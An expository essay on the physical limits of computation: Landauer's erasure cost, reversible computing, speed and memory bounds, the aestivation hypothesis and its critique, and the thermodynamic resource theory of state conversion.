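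These figures cover only the work done on the bit itself. The laser that held the bead ran at 15 milliwatts or more, so a ten-second erasure used at least 0.15 joules of light, about 5 × 10¹⁹ times Landauer's limit.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer thought that a useful computer had to throw information away. Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, proved that it does not. A computer could avoid erasure by recording every step it takes, but it would eventually fill its memory with these records and have to wipe them. Bennett's solution has three stages:

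1. Run the computation forwards, saving every intermediate result.
2. Copy the answer onto blank memory.
3. Run the computation backwards, which undoes each intermediate result in turn.

The computer ends with the original input, a copy of the answer, and its working memory blank again. Suppose it computes whether three bits a, b and c are all 1. It writes "a AND b" to one blank bit, writes the AND of that bit and c to a second, and copies this answer to a third. Each step flips a bit only if certain other bits are 1, so repeating the step undoes it. Repeating the two AND steps in reverse order therefore clears the first two bits and leaves the copy in the third.

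This method saves energy, but it takes about twice as many steps and a lot of temporary storage. A job of a trillion steps would need a trillion records. Bennett showed that the computer could save space by splitting the job into segments and clearing the records after each one. If that trillion-step job itself uses a million units of memory, the temporary storage falls to about two billion units, but the computer must run every step twice forwards and twice backwards.

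Some experimental evidence suggests that computing without erasure can dissipate less energy than Landauer's limit. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a test in which researchers moved electric charge across a resistor. When the transfer erased no information, it could dissipate much less than kT ln 2.

### The costs that remain

Even a reversible computer needs blank memory for its answers. An agent that keeps accumulating answers has to find or make a blank bit for every bit it stores, and making one from a random bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy. The minimum energy therefore depends on the length of the answer, not the length of the calculation, so a trillion-step computation with a yes-or-no answer needs only one blank bit.

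Correcting errors also takes energy. Heat occasionally knocks a bit into the wrong state, and removing the unwanted information takes at least kT ln 2 per error. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, the paper that Bennett and colleagues criticise, note that errors are rarer at lower temperatures and in larger, heavier bits. The chance that heat carries a bit over the energy barrier between its states falls exponentially with the barrier's height. Raising the barrier from 20 kT to 40 kT makes such errors about 500 million times rarer, so an agent with plenty of matter can save energy by building larger bits.

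Friction is harder to avoid. Bennett discussed a design by Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli in which each ball represents a 1, and perfectly elastic balls bounce off one another and off fixed mirrors. In theory it computes at full speed and wastes no energy. But each collision roughly doubles any error in a ball's path, so an initial error of one part in 10¹⁵ would ruin the calculation after a few dozen collisions.

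Bennett thought it more realistic to let the parts jiggle at random, as molecules do, with a weak force pushing them in the right direction. This kind of computer takes nearly as many steps backwards as forwards. A stronger push makes it faster but wastes more energy, and the waste per step approaches zero only as the speed approaches zero. The enzymes that copy DNA work similarly and use 20 to 100 kT per letter copied.

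Going slower also leaves more time for errors, so there is a best speed. Bennett and colleagues reason that friction costs less per step the longer the step takes, while the cost of errors grows with time. Suppose a step lasting t microseconds costs

1/t + 0.0001t

in units of kT. A one-microsecond step costs about 1 kT, nearly all of it friction. The cheapest step lasts 100 microseconds and costs 0.02 kT. At room temperature, a joule then buys 1.2 × 10²² steps instead of 2.4 × 10²⁰. But each computer now runs a hundred times more slowly, so an agent that wants as many steps per second as before needs a hundred computers, and a job that it can divide between them.

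### Limits on speed and memory

Energy limits speed in a way that has nothing to do with waste. In quantum mechanics, a system needs a minimum time to change into a state that a measurement could reliably tell apart from the old one. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* (1998), proved that this time is at least

h / 4E

where h is Planck's constant and E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible level. With one joule, a system can switch back and forth between two states at most 6 × 10³³ times a second. For a long sequence of different states, the maximum is half that.

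*Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) gives the maximum number of operations a computer can perform as proportional to the energy it holds multiplied by the time it holds it. A thousandth of a joule held for a thousand seconds therefore allows as many operations as one joule held for one second. The computer does not use up this energy, since it can draw it from a battery, use it to run a logic gate, and return it.

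The physicist Seth Lloyd applied this bound to an "ultimate laptop" weighing one kilogram and filling one litre (Lloyd, *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, 2000). If all its mass were available as energy, it would have 9 × 10¹⁶ joules and could perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Its memory has a separate limit, which depends on how many states the computer could be in. Lloyd estimated that limit at about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

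Doubling the laptop's energy doubles its maximum speed but increases its maximum memory by only about 70%. Doubling its volume increases the maximum memory by nearly 20% and doesn't change the maximum speed. If the laptop were compressed to its smallest possible volume, where it becomes a black hole, it could still perform as many operations a second but would hold only 4 × 10¹⁶ bits.

The ultimate laptop would run at more than half a billion degrees, and Lloyd compared its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, correcting the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the power output of the Sun. He also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. It would hold about 10²⁵ bits and perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second, but reading just 1% of its memory one bit at a time, at a trillion bits a second,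 would take thousands of years.

These speed limits assume that every operation must put the computer into a clearly distinguishable new state. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) showed that this is not necessary. In Jordan's design, the computer is spread across many stages of the calculation at once, as a quantum wave. The operations happen in a definite order, but the timing of each is very uncertain. The wave can pass through any number of operations while the computer as a whole goes through only a few distinguishable states, so there is no fixed maximum number of operations per second per joule.

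In the simplest version of the design, the clock that tracks the calculation needs an extra quantum bit for every operation, so the design saves energy by using more matter. Jordan concluded that a true speed limit must also account for how densely matter can hold information and how fast signals can travel. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives limits for the ultimate laptop that are a thousand times tighter than Lloyd's when its parts work in parallel, and a billion times tighter when they work in sequence.

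### Why computation has no single price

The main limits measure different things:

| Resource | What it limits | Theoretical maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Free energy that the computer spends | Bits erased | 3.5 × 10²⁰ per joule at 300 K |
| Energy that the computer holds | Operations per second | 6 × 10³³ per joule, on Lloyd's assumption |
| Matter and space | Bits stored | 2 × 10³¹ for one kilogram in one litre |
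| Time | Steps that depend on earlier ones | One signal across 10 cm every 0.3 nanoseconds |

An agent keeping a permanent archive mostly needs matter, plus enough free energy to prepare blank memory and correct errors. An agent searching for a password can divide the work among many slow, efficient computers, so extra machines help it greatly. If each step of a calculation needs results from every part of a large machine, adding machines can slow the calculation, because signals have further to travel.

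Free energy can be converted into computation, but the rate depends on the job and on how much matter and time the agent has. This weakens the claim that free energy works like a currency. Prices in money also depend on time, since express delivery costs extra. But a customer can pay the extra, whereas no amount of energy can send a signal across a computer faster than light.

### How far today's hardware is from the limit

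According to Nvidia's specifications, its B200 chip, widely used in AI data centres in 2025, draws about 1,000 watts and performs about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second. That is 2.2 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, nearly 80 million times Landauer's limit for one bit. A single eight-bit multiplication takes hundreds of logic gates, so the gap per gate is closer to a factor of a hundred thousand.

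Landauer's limit does not constrain AI now, because chips use far more energy than kT to switch quickly and reliably, and then turn nearly all of it into heat. Bennett compared this to stopping a car with its brakes instead of storing its kinetic energy in a flywheel. Making each electrical pulse from new energy is usually simpler than recovering the energy of the last one.

Some experimental circuits recover energy that conventional ones waste. Lloyd mentioned reversible-logic circuits that already wasted considerably less energy than conventional ones, and in 2025 the start-up Vaire Computing reported recovering some of the energy in a test chip's circuits. The enzymes that copy DNA are much nearer the limit than these circuits, but take far longer per step.

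The gap between current and possible hardware shows how much Bostrom's condition of mature technology matters. The B200 performs about 4.5 trillion eight-bit operations per joule. Better hardware might perform many thousands of times more, so for now an agent using current chips could gain more by improving them than by collecting more energy.

### Does computation measure what a goal can achieve?

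Sandberg and colleagues explicitly assume that more resources would help with almost any goal, and they measure how much value an agent could create by how much information it can process and store. They reason that an agent can use its resources to run happy minds if its goal is happiness, or to produce and store knowledge if its goal is knowledge. They say that even an agent that values acting for its own sake can be seen as processing information, because an action with a noticeable effect leaves the world in a distinguishable new state, which is a change of information.

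That last step proves less than it seems to. Every noticeable action changes some information, but the amount is a poor guide to the energy and matter the action requires. Lifting a one-kilogram stone onto a shelf a metre high could change a single bit in a description of the room, from "floor" to "shelf". Resetting one bit of memory at room temperature takes at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Lifting the stone takes 9.8 joules, over 10²¹ times as much.

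Bennett and colleagues partly defend the comparison. They consider a civilisation that wants to arrange matter in particular ways, such as into galaxy-sized sculptures. An efficient machine could recover most of the energy it used to move things and would lose only what went to friction, much as a reversible computer loses energy only to friction and errors. Both projects use up negentropy, so it can serve as a measure for both. But this shows only that they use the same resource, since a civilisation that wanted the sculpture would not get it by using the same negentropy for calculations.

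The number of operations is most useful as a measure when an agent wants information, such as a proof or a forecast, but it can still be misleading because it leaves out communication delays. Sandberg and colleagues describe a civilisation so large that a message takes 326 million years to cross it. Its regions could work independently to create many separate happy minds, though this is a computational goal only if a running program can feel happiness. The civilisation would complete far fewer steps in the same time on a task where every step requires an up-to-date picture of the whole civilisation.

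Other goals require physical changes that a simulation can't provide. A computer can forecast tomorrow's rain, but a farmer who wants ten millimetres of rain on a one-hectare field needs 100 tonnes of water. More computation might help the farmer find a nearer well, a more efficient pump or a crop that needs less water, but it can't replace the water itself.

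## Does energy buy more if it is spent later?

Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, is lower in colder surroundings, and the cosmic background radiation that surrounds everyone is cooling. An agent that mainly wants computation might therefore do better to save its energy for later. Sandberg and colleagues used this argument to explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations. Under their aestivation hypothesis, named after the word for sleeping through a hot summer, the aliens may have already claimed their resources and be sleeping until the universe cools. Bennett and colleagues replied that energy is the wrong measure of what such an agent saves.

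### The argument for waiting

The case for waiting runs as follows:

1. Even a reversible computer has to erase some bits, to correct errors and to make blank memory.
2. Each erasure takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature of the bath that finally takes the heat.
3. In the far future the coldest natural bath will be the background radiation, which now has a temperature of 2.7 kelvin and cools as the universe expands.
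4. The expansion is becoming exponential, so this temperature will halve every ten to fifteen billion years.
5. After each halving, a stored joule buys twice as many erasures.

The cooling eventually stops. In a universe that expands exponentially, every observer has a horizon, and nothing beyond it can ever reach them. The horizon gives off faint radiation, which Sandberg and colleagues estimate has a temperature of about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. The background will have cooled to this level in about 1.4 trillion years, and an agent that waits any longer gains nothing. A joule can then power about 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it can today. If an agent could turn the Earth's whole mass into energy, it could power more erasures then than the entire observable universe could power now.

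Such a floor gives an agent a definite time to start computing. Without it, the agent would always do better to wait a little longer, so it would never compute anything. The agent also has little reason to start early, because a joule used one halving before the end allows half as much computation as a joule used at the end, and one used ten halvings before allows about a thousandth.

Waiting makes sense only if the stored energy is very safe. The value of a joule grows by about one part in 20 billion each year, so an agent should not wait if its yearly chance of losing everything is higher than that. Sandberg and colleagues expect a mature civilisation to have removed most such dangers. It could also pause its minds so the wait would not feel long.

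The full factor of 10³⁰ is out of reach in practice, because the heat from computing warms the computer. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a civilisation the size of a supercluster of galaxies that used one watt in total would settle at 2.8 × 10⁻¹¹ kelvin, ten billion billion times hotter than the temperature floor. If the civilisation cuts its power to a sixteenth, its temperature halves and its energy store allows twice as many erasures, though the store takes sixteen times as long to use. Near the floor, the heat from a single erasure would take about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away.

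They consider 10⁻⁸ kelvin more realistic, because below that temperature quantum tunnelling causes more errors than heat does. The cosmic background will cool to that temperature in about 270 billion years. A joule will then erase about 270 million times as many bits as it does today.

### One bit of order for one bit of error

The second step assumes that the heat has to go into a bath. To examine this, Bennett and colleagues built a model of the argument with four parts:

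- a memory tape, blank at first, that fills with random bits as the computer makes errors
- a reservoir that supplies energy as work
- a bath, standing for the background radiation, whose temperature falls on a fixed schedule
- a machine that uses work to move entropy off the tape.

If the reservoir can't hold any entropy, all the entropy on the tape must go into the bath, and the reservoir must supply the energy set by Landauer's limit for each bit. In this version of the model, the same amount of energy can erase more bits if it is used later, as Sandberg and colleagues concluded.

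A reservoir that can do an enormous amount of work but absorb no entropy is very unusual. The real universe is full of things that are out of equilibrium with one another, such as hot stars and cold gas, and all of them have room for more entropy. If a reservoir has a hot part and a cold part, an engine running between them can power the erasing machine, which can push the tape's entropy into the cold part until both parts reach the same temperature. The number of bits erased by then equals the negentropy the reservoir started with, (S_max − S) / (k ln 2), so each bit of negentropy erases one bit of error. The temperature of the sky does not appear in the formula because the process releases nothing into the sky.

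The two one-kilogram iron blocks at 100 °C and 0 °C, for example, hold about 1.1 × 10²⁴ bits of negentropy. An engine between them produces work, which the machine uses to erase a tape, and the heat from the erasures goes back into the blocks. The blocks finish at 50 °C with all their original energy, as they would if they had simply touched, but the agent now has 1.1 × 10²⁴ blank bits.

The agent can still run the warm blocks against the cold sky later. If it does, it gets exactly as many erasures in total as if it had kept the blocks at 100 °C and 0 °C until then, whatever the sky's temperature. In *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active*, a blog post about the paper, co-author Robin Hanson compared this to a savings account with no penalty for early withdrawal.

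If the heat from the erasures went into a sky at 3 kelvin instead of back into the blocks, the engine's 3.5 kilojoules of work would erase about a hundred times as many bits. But that energy would then be spent, and it could have erased far more bits in a colder era.

### An earlier round of the same dispute

Hanson had been making this point since the 1990s. In December 1997 the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested on a mailing list that advanced civilisations would cool their computers with black holes, which can be much colder than the background radiation. In *Re: the ultimate refrigerator*, Hanson (1997) replied that erasing a bit produces one bit of entropy at any temperature, and that "Negentropy is the real resource; not free energy."

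Dai (1997) replied that free energy was also a real resource. An agent with free energy F can extract at most F/T of negentropy from a source at temperature T, so it gets more per joule from a colder source.

Hanson then argued that if erasing bits took less energy in the cold, someone could build a perpetual motion machine by blanking bits where it is cold and letting them become random again where it is hot. Blanking a bit at 3 kelvin takes 2.9 × 10⁻²³ joules. At 300 kelvin, the same blank bit can do 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of work as it becomes random, a hundred times as much. Dai pointed out that an ordinary heat engine does the same thing. The work comes from the heat of the warm surroundings, and 1% of that heat ends up in the cold, as it does in an ideal engine running between 300 and 3 kelvin, which turns the other 99% into work.

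An agent that saves energy by erasing bits at a low temperature uses up the same temperature difference that could run a heat engine. By January 1998, Dai agreed that an agent could get the same result by erasing bits at a high temperature and running a heat engine.

Sandberg and Hanson discussed this question in June 2014, three years before the aestivation paper. Hanson (2014), in *for the fermi paradox fans*, argued that a store should be counted as negentropy. Sandberg asked whether making one bit of negentropy doesn't require kT ln 2 of energy at the current temperature. It does if the agent can release heat only into a bath at that temperature. An agent that already has a hot object and a cold one doesn't need to make any negentropy.

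Black holes complicate the case for waiting, even for someone who measures resources in joules. Dai calculated that a shell at 1 kelvin around a black hole of the Sun's mass could get rid of 6.5 × 10²³ bits of entropy a second using 6.2 watts. That is less than half the energy per bit needed to discard entropy into today's background radiation. Larger holes are colder, and Sandberg and colleagues mention in a footnote that a hole of a billion solar masses will stay colder than the background for another 520 billion years.

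### The greedy strategy and the patient one

Suppose an agent has used up every difference inside its reservoir, which now has the same temperature throughout. Its only remaining source of free energy is the temperature difference between the reservoir and the colder sky. Bennett and colleagues agree that the agent should wait in this case.

The most work the agent can get is the reservoir's free energy, with the sky as the bath. Dividing that by kT ln 2, where T is the sky's temperature, gives the number of bits the agent can erase:

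N = (C / k ln 2)(b − 1 − ln b)

Here C is the reservoir's heat capacity, assumed constant, and b is the reservoir's initial temperature divided by the sky's. A convenient unit is C/(k ln 2), which is about 4.7 × 10²⁵ bits for a kilogram of iron with its heat capacity at room temperature.

Suppose a reservoir is at 300 kelvin and the sky cools from 3 kelvin to 0.3. An agent that waits until the sky has cooled has b = 300/0.3 = 1,000, so it erases 1,000 − 1 − ln 1,000 ≈ 992.1 units.

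A greedy agent runs its engine at once. Its b is 100, so it erases 100 − 1 − 4.6 = 94.4 units, which leaves the reservoir at 3 kelvin. As the sky cools further, the agent runs the engine again whenever a gap opens up. How much it gets from the later rounds depends on how often it stops to collect:

| Later rounds, in equal temperature ratios | Units erased in the later rounds | Total units |
|---|---|---|
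| 1 | 6.70 | 101.1 |
| 2 | 2.02 | 96.4 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 94.7 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 94.4 |

Once the rounds are small, halving their size doubles their number but cuts the gain from each to about a quarter, so the total gain roughly halves. An agent that never pauses, which is the limit of ever smaller rounds, therefore gains nothing from the falling temperature. Its reservoir cools along with the sky and loses its remaining heat across a temperature difference too small to drive an engine.

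If the sky cools to 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, the patient agent erases about 10³⁰ times as many bits as the greedy one. Sandberg and colleagues' multiplier is therefore correct for an agent in this position, but Bennett and colleagues argue that no one will be in it for a very long time. The agent must first control all the matter it can reach, well enough to stop any of it from wasting negentropy, and all of that matter must have come to equilibrium, perhaps after eons of computing.

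### Walls around the sky

Even an agent whose reservoir has come to equilibrium does not have to wait. It can build a large insulated container around empty space. The container is full of background radiation at the sky's current temperature, so it can serve as a second, colder reservoir. An engine running between the two reservoirs can power more erasures. The heat and entropy stay inside the container instead of escaping into the sky, so the agent gives up nothing it could have used later.

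Bennett and colleagues say the agent can repeat this for as long as it can find matter for the walls. Cold inert matter in equilibrium with everything else would have no thermodynamic value in a universe that was not expanding. It has value in ours because it can be made into walls that keep a region from cooling along with the rest of the universe. The falling temperature therefore gives the agent another reason to take control of matter, including matter that holds no free energy.

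The containers would have to be huge, however. A cube of 3-kelvin radiation 1,300 kilometres on each side holds only about as much energy as the kilogram of iron gives up in the example. Larger containers need less wall for each cubic metre they enclose, but an agent could still run out of material for walls long before it ran out of space to enclose.

### Erasing bits and lifting stones

Bennett and colleagues add that the same reasons to wait or not to wait apply to goals other than computing, such as those of their example civilisation, which builds sculptures.

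Waiting for the sky to cool helps much more with projects whose only lasting effect is to produce entropy than with projects that need a fixed number of joules. A kilogram of iron at 300 kelvin can deliver 127 kilojoules of work when the sky is at 3 kelvin and 134 when it is at 0.3 kelvin. An agent that wants to erase bits can erase over ten times as many by waiting. But if it wants to lift one-kilogram stones onto a shelf a metre high and leave them there, it can lift about 13,000 now or 13,700 later. It could recover the energy by taking the stones down, but that would undo what it wanted to achieve.

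A joule of work stored in a battery can lift the same weight to the same height in any era, but it can erase more bits as the sky cools. The exchange rate between lifting and computing therefore changes over time, and neither joules nor bits of negentropy convert to both at a fixed rate. An agent that doesn't yet know which it will want has to track its capacity for each separately.

Later authors have used different units. Wright (2023) starts from entropy in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, a study of structures that would surround a star to capture its light. Each operation that erases memory creates k ln 2 of entropy, and the temperature determines how many joules that requires. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* measures what a computation requires by the free energy it uses, because every operation needs some and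 wastes part of it.

Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, uses both energy and entropy. The scale ranks civilisations by how many bits of matter they can set to a chosen value each second, and it measures their efficiency in joules against the temperature of today's sky. The general limit behind the scale is based on entropy instead. A civilisation can set random bits only as fast as it can dispose of the resulting entropy. Following Bennett and colleagues, Gurses allows that entropy to go into a stock of low-entropy matter as well as a heat sink.

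Gurses also derives a limit that applies however the agent disposes of its entropy. Everything inside one observer's horizon can absorb only enough entropy for a total of about 5 × 10¹²² irreversible operations. The most patient civilisation that Sandberg and colleagues consider, which spreads its use of a supercluster's ordinary matter over the longest possible time, would perform about 10¹¹⁵ operations.

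### What the dispute leaves open

Bennett and colleagues, like Sandberg and colleagues, treat the sky as an infinite heat bath. But the real background radiation thins out as it cools, so exchanging heat with it takes longer and longer, and the radiation in a limited region can vibrate in only a limited number of ways. Bennett and colleagues warn that these limits could undo both the argument for waiting and their reply to it. They also leave open how well any material can insulate over such long times, and what difference the finite size of atoms makes.

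At the coldest temperatures, even the properties of light are uncertain. Physicists normally assume the photon has no mass, but experiments have ruled out only masses above about 10⁻¹⁸ electronvolts, and a mass of 10⁻³⁵ electronvolts would be enough to matter near the minimum temperature. Bennett and colleagues do not claim that waiting would be worthwhile in a realistic model of the universe, even for an agent that had used up everything else.

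Sandberg and colleagues acknowledge that if an agent could turn energy into something it values without computing, the energy needed to erase information would no longer matter, and the agent would have no reason to wait. They also point out that an agent might erase information by using up an ordered supply of some other conserved quantity, such as the spin of particles, instead of energy. Making that supply would presumably take work, unless the agent found one in nature.

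The two sides disagree less about gathering resources than about spending them. In Sandberg and colleagues' proposal, a civilisation expands first and sleeps afterwards, because the expansion of the universe carries distant matter out of reach. Sandberg and colleagues consider the waste in the meantime minor, since a typical star radiates away less than 0.1% of its mass over its lifetime, a small loss next to the 10³⁰-fold gain from waiting. Readers on a web forum objected that the losses are still astronomical, so a sleeping civilisation would want to collect stars and dust before they were lost.

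The objection is stronger if the agent measures its resources in negentropy. Starlight that escapes carries away a temperature difference that the agent could have used at any time, so the agent has a reason to capture the light now, and it can then start computing straight away. *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* recommends starting the computers as soon as possible but running them slowly to reduce friction. Hanson adds that even a civilisation with nothing to compute would have to stay fairly active to watch for attacks on its stored resources.

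## Is there a theorem that free energy decides what can be turned into what?

Such a theorem exists for very large numbers of identical systems. It fails for single small systems, although physicists have found ways to recover much of it. It comes from the resource theory of thermodynamics, which is the closest physics has come to proving the exchange claim.

A resource theory specifies what an agent can do for free and works out what else it could do with additional resources. *A Study in Thermal* (2025) outlines the usual ingredients: free states, free operations that cannot turn a free state into a valuable one, and a quantity called a monotone that free operations cannot increase.

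*Currencies in resource theories* (Krämer and del Rio, 2016) uses this framework to define a currency as a set of standard resources that an agent can rank by value, so that a more valuable one always converts into a less valuable one. Enough of the currency must buy anything in a chosen range of goods, and each of those goods must sell for some amount of it, possibly zero. An item's cost is the least currency that buys it, and its yield is the most currency it sells for. The yield can never exceed the cost, or an agent could create currency by buying and selling the same item. If the two are equal, the currency is "tight" for that item. When a currency is tight for everything, a single price for each item determines every possible exchange.

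The usual currency in thermodynamics is work, stored for example in a raised weight. The exchange claim then becomes the question of whether work is tight for every state, with free energy determining how much work is exchanged for each one.

### What an agent can do for free

A state, in the simplest version of the theory, is a list of how likely a system is to be at each of its energy levels. Physicists call the free operations thermal operations. With a bath at temperature T, the agent may:

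1. bring in any system that is in equilibrium with the bath
2. make its systems interact in any way that exactly conserves their total energy
3. discard any part of the result.

Nothing else is free, so the agent has to account for every battery and engine it uses.

*Reliability of asymptotic work extraction* (2026) gives the reason for the first rule. An agent can always get an equilibrium state by leaving a system in contact with the bath and waiting, and no number of equilibrium states can do any work.

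*The second laws of quantum thermodynamics* (Brandão, Horodecki and colleagues, 2013) shows that no other kind of state could be free, because an unlimited supply of it would make every conversion possible. In a cold room, for example, an agent with unlimited hot iron could run an engine forever and make whatever it liked.

### The rate for very many copies

The positive result comes from an earlier paper by some of the same physicists, Brandão, Horodecki and colleagues (2011), *The Resource Theory of Quantum States Out of Thermal Equilibrium*. Suppose an agent has a huge number of copies of state ρ and wants copies of state σ. The number of copies of σ it can get from each copy of ρ is at most

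R = (F(ρ) − F_eq) / (F(σ) − F_eq)

where F_eq is the free energy the system has in equilibrium with the bath. The agent can get as close to this rate as it likes by using more copies. It can also convert them back at the inverse rate, so a round trip loses almost nothing.

If a memory's bits have the same energy whether they hold 0 or 1, each bit is equally likely to be either in equilibrium. A blank bit has kT ln 2 more free energy than a bit in equilibrium. A bit that is 0 with 89% probability has half a bit of entropy, so it has half that excess free energy. A million of these bits therefore convert into about 500,000 blank bits.

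The reason is the law of large numbers. Out of a million such bits, about 110,000 will be 1s. There are about 2^500,000 ways to arrange that many 1s, all equally likely. The agent can relabel the arrangements so that 500,000 of the bits record which one it has, which leaves the other 500,000 blank. With so many copies, only the total energy and the number of likely arrangements matter, not the details of the original probabilities. When the levels differ in energy, the bath supplies or absorbs the difference.

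A reversible rate must also be the best possible one. If some other method gave more copies of σ, the agent could convert them back at the reversible rate and end up with more of ρ than it started with. It could then repeat the cycle to get unlimited resources from a small supply.

### Four levels of equal energy

The law of large numbers does not help an agent that has only one system. Consider two systems, each with four levels of equal energy and these probabilities:

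- A: 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0
- B: 0.8107, 0.0631, 0.0631, 0.0631

The two states each have one bit of entropy, so they have the same free energy, about 0.693 kT above equilibrium. But thermal operations cannot turn either one into the other.

The test is called majorization. List the probabilities from largest to smallest and add them up one at a time:

| Levels counted | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8107 |
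| 2 | 1 | 0.8738 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9369 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

One state majorizes another if each of its running totals is at least as large as the other's. When all levels have equal energy, an agent can turn one state into another exactly when the first majorizes the second. B's running total is larger after one level and A's is larger after two, so neither majorizes the other.

A guessing game shows why this is the right test. The running total for two levels is the chance of finding the system in one of two levels the agent names in advance. Free operations on equal levels amount to shuffling them at random, which cannot improve anyone's best guess. They therefore cannot turn either state into the other, because turning A into B would raise the chance of success with one guess from 50% to 81%, and turning B into A would raise the chance with two guesses from 87% to 100%.

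When levels have different energies, the test compares each level's probability with its equilibrium value. Horodecki and Oppenheim (2011) derived this general test in *Fundamental limitations for quantum and nanoscale thermodynamics*, along with the work a single system can supply and the work needed to make one.

For a system with four levels of equal energy, the work an agent can be certain of extracting is kT ln(4/m), where m is the number of levels the system might be in. The work needed to make the state is kT ln(4p), where p is the probability of the most likely level. Making system A takes 0.693 kT of work, all of which the agent can recover. Making system B takes 1.176 kT, but the agent can't be certain of recovering any of it, because B might be in any of the four levels. An agent willing to accept a 6.3% chance of failure can ignore one of B's unlikely levels and extract 0.288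 kT.

### Many free energies

In their paper on the second laws, Brandão and colleagues replaced the single free energy with a whole family, one for each value of a number α from zero upwards. For four equal levels with probabilities p₁ to p₄, the amount above equilibrium is

kT [ln 4 + ln(p₁^α + p₂^α + p₃^α + p₄^α) / (α − 1)]

At α = 0, all that matters is how many levels are possible. As α rises, the likeliest levels count for more, and in the limit only the likeliest one matters. The ordinary free energy is the limit as α approaches 1. In units of kT, the two systems compare as follows:

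| α | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| ½ | 0.693 | 0.380 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.693 | 0.985 |
| infinite | 0.693 | 1.176 |

Without added work, a conversion is possible only if none of these quantities increases. If any would increase, the agent has to add enough work to cover the largest increase. A and B have the same free energy, but turning A into B takes 0.483 kT of work and turning B into A takes 0.693 kT, so a round trip takes 1.176 kT. Making A from a worthless equilibrium state also takes 0.693 kT, so starting with B saves the agent no work.

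The gap closes as the number of copies grows. By a rough estimate, an agent that accepts a 0.1% chance of failure could extract about 55% of the free energy of 100 copies of B, 96% for 10,000 copies and 99.6% for a million. The review *Catalysis in Quantum Information Theory* (2023) describes how the many conditions merge into the familiar one. The differences are therefore usually negligible for bulk matter, but Brandão and colleagues point out that the extra conditions can still matter for a single large object if long-range forces link its parts.

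### Borrowing a catalyst

These conditions already allow the agent to borrow another system, called a catalyst, as long as the agent returns it unchanged. Suppose one system has probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, and another has 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Neither majorizes the other. But if the agent borrows a two-level system with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the first system together with the catalyst majorizes the second together with the catalyst. The agent can therefore turn the first system into the second and give the catalyst back.

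Which conversions are possible depends on how exactly the agent must restore the catalyst. If the catalyst only has to end up nearly unchanged, and can be as large as the agent likes, every conversion becomes possible, including moving heat from a cold body to a hot one without doing any work. Physicists call this embezzling, because the agent takes a little from each part of an enormous system and the total change is too small to notice.

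A less suspicious relaxation restores the single free energy as the criterion. In *Correlating thermal machines and the second law at the nanoscale*, Müller (2017) required the catalyst to end with exactly its original probabilities, but let it become correlated with the system. An agent can then turn one state into another, with as small an error as it likes, whenever the ordinary free energy does not increase. This includes turning A into B and back, apart from rounding in the probabilities.

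In Müller's example, a machine heats a two-level system, raising the probability of the upper level from its equilibrium value of one-third to one-half. The free energy difference is only about 0.06 kT, but without correlations the machine needs at least 0.4 kT of work. With a two-level correlated catalyst it needs 0.26 kT, and larger catalysts can bring the work arbitrarily close to 0.06 kT.

The catalyst may need to be very large. In another of Müller's examples, which converts a three-level system, one part of the catalyst has about 10³⁰ possible states, as many as 100 two-level particles. The agent can reuse the catalyst only on systems that the catalyst has not yet touched. Müller's result is also weaker for extracting work than for using it, because his extraction method has a tiny chance of failing in each cycle and will eventually fail if the agent repeats it enough.

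### Superpositions of energy

A quantum system can also be in a superposition of energy levels, which is different from being in a single unknown level. Thermal operations cannot create such superpositions from states that have none. The many-copy theorem covers them only if the agent has a small extra supply of superposition, although the amount needed per copy shrinks towards zero as the number of copies grows.

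Yamanouchi and Shiraishi (2026), in *Optimal asymptotic pure-state conversion under thermal operations*, worked out the best rate without this supply for states that are completely known. It is the smaller of two ratios, the ratio of free energies above equilibrium, as before, and the ratio of energy variances, which measure how widely each state is spread over different energies.

In their example, state X is an equal superposition of two levels, and state Y has two-thirds of its weight on the lower level and one-third on the upper. Near absolute zero, the free energy ratio would give 1,500 copies of Y for every 1,000 of X, but the variance ratio allows only 1,125. Free energy sets the limit in the other direction, so turning those copies back gives 750 copies of X, a quarter fewer than the agent started with.

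Shiraishi and Takagi (2025), in *Recovery of the second law in fully quantum thermodynamics*, proved that when correlated catalysts are allowed, the ordinary free energy again decides which conversions are possible. The starting state needs at least a little of the right kind of superposition, which almost every state has. So whether free energy alone is enough depends on what the agent can borrow and in what condition it has to return it.

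### Paying for erasure in spin

The theory so far takes energy to be the only conserved quantity that matters. Vaccaro and Barnett (2010), in *Information erasure without an energy cost*, showed that an agent could erase a bit using angular momentum instead. They considered particles whose spin points either up or down, with the same energy either way. Down stands for 0 and up for 1, and the agent has a reservoir in which most spins point down. It erases a random bit as follows:

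1. Let the memory exchange spin with the reservoir. If one in ten reservoir spins points up, the chance that the memory holds a 1 falls to 10%.
2. Add a fresh spin that points down, and flip it if the memory points up. The memory is now a pair of spins that are either both down or both up.
3. Let the pair exchange spin with the reservoir two units at a time. This makes "both up" much rarer, with a chance of about 1.2%.
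4. Keep adding spins in the same way. The next round reduces the chance to about 0.14%, and it continues towards zero.

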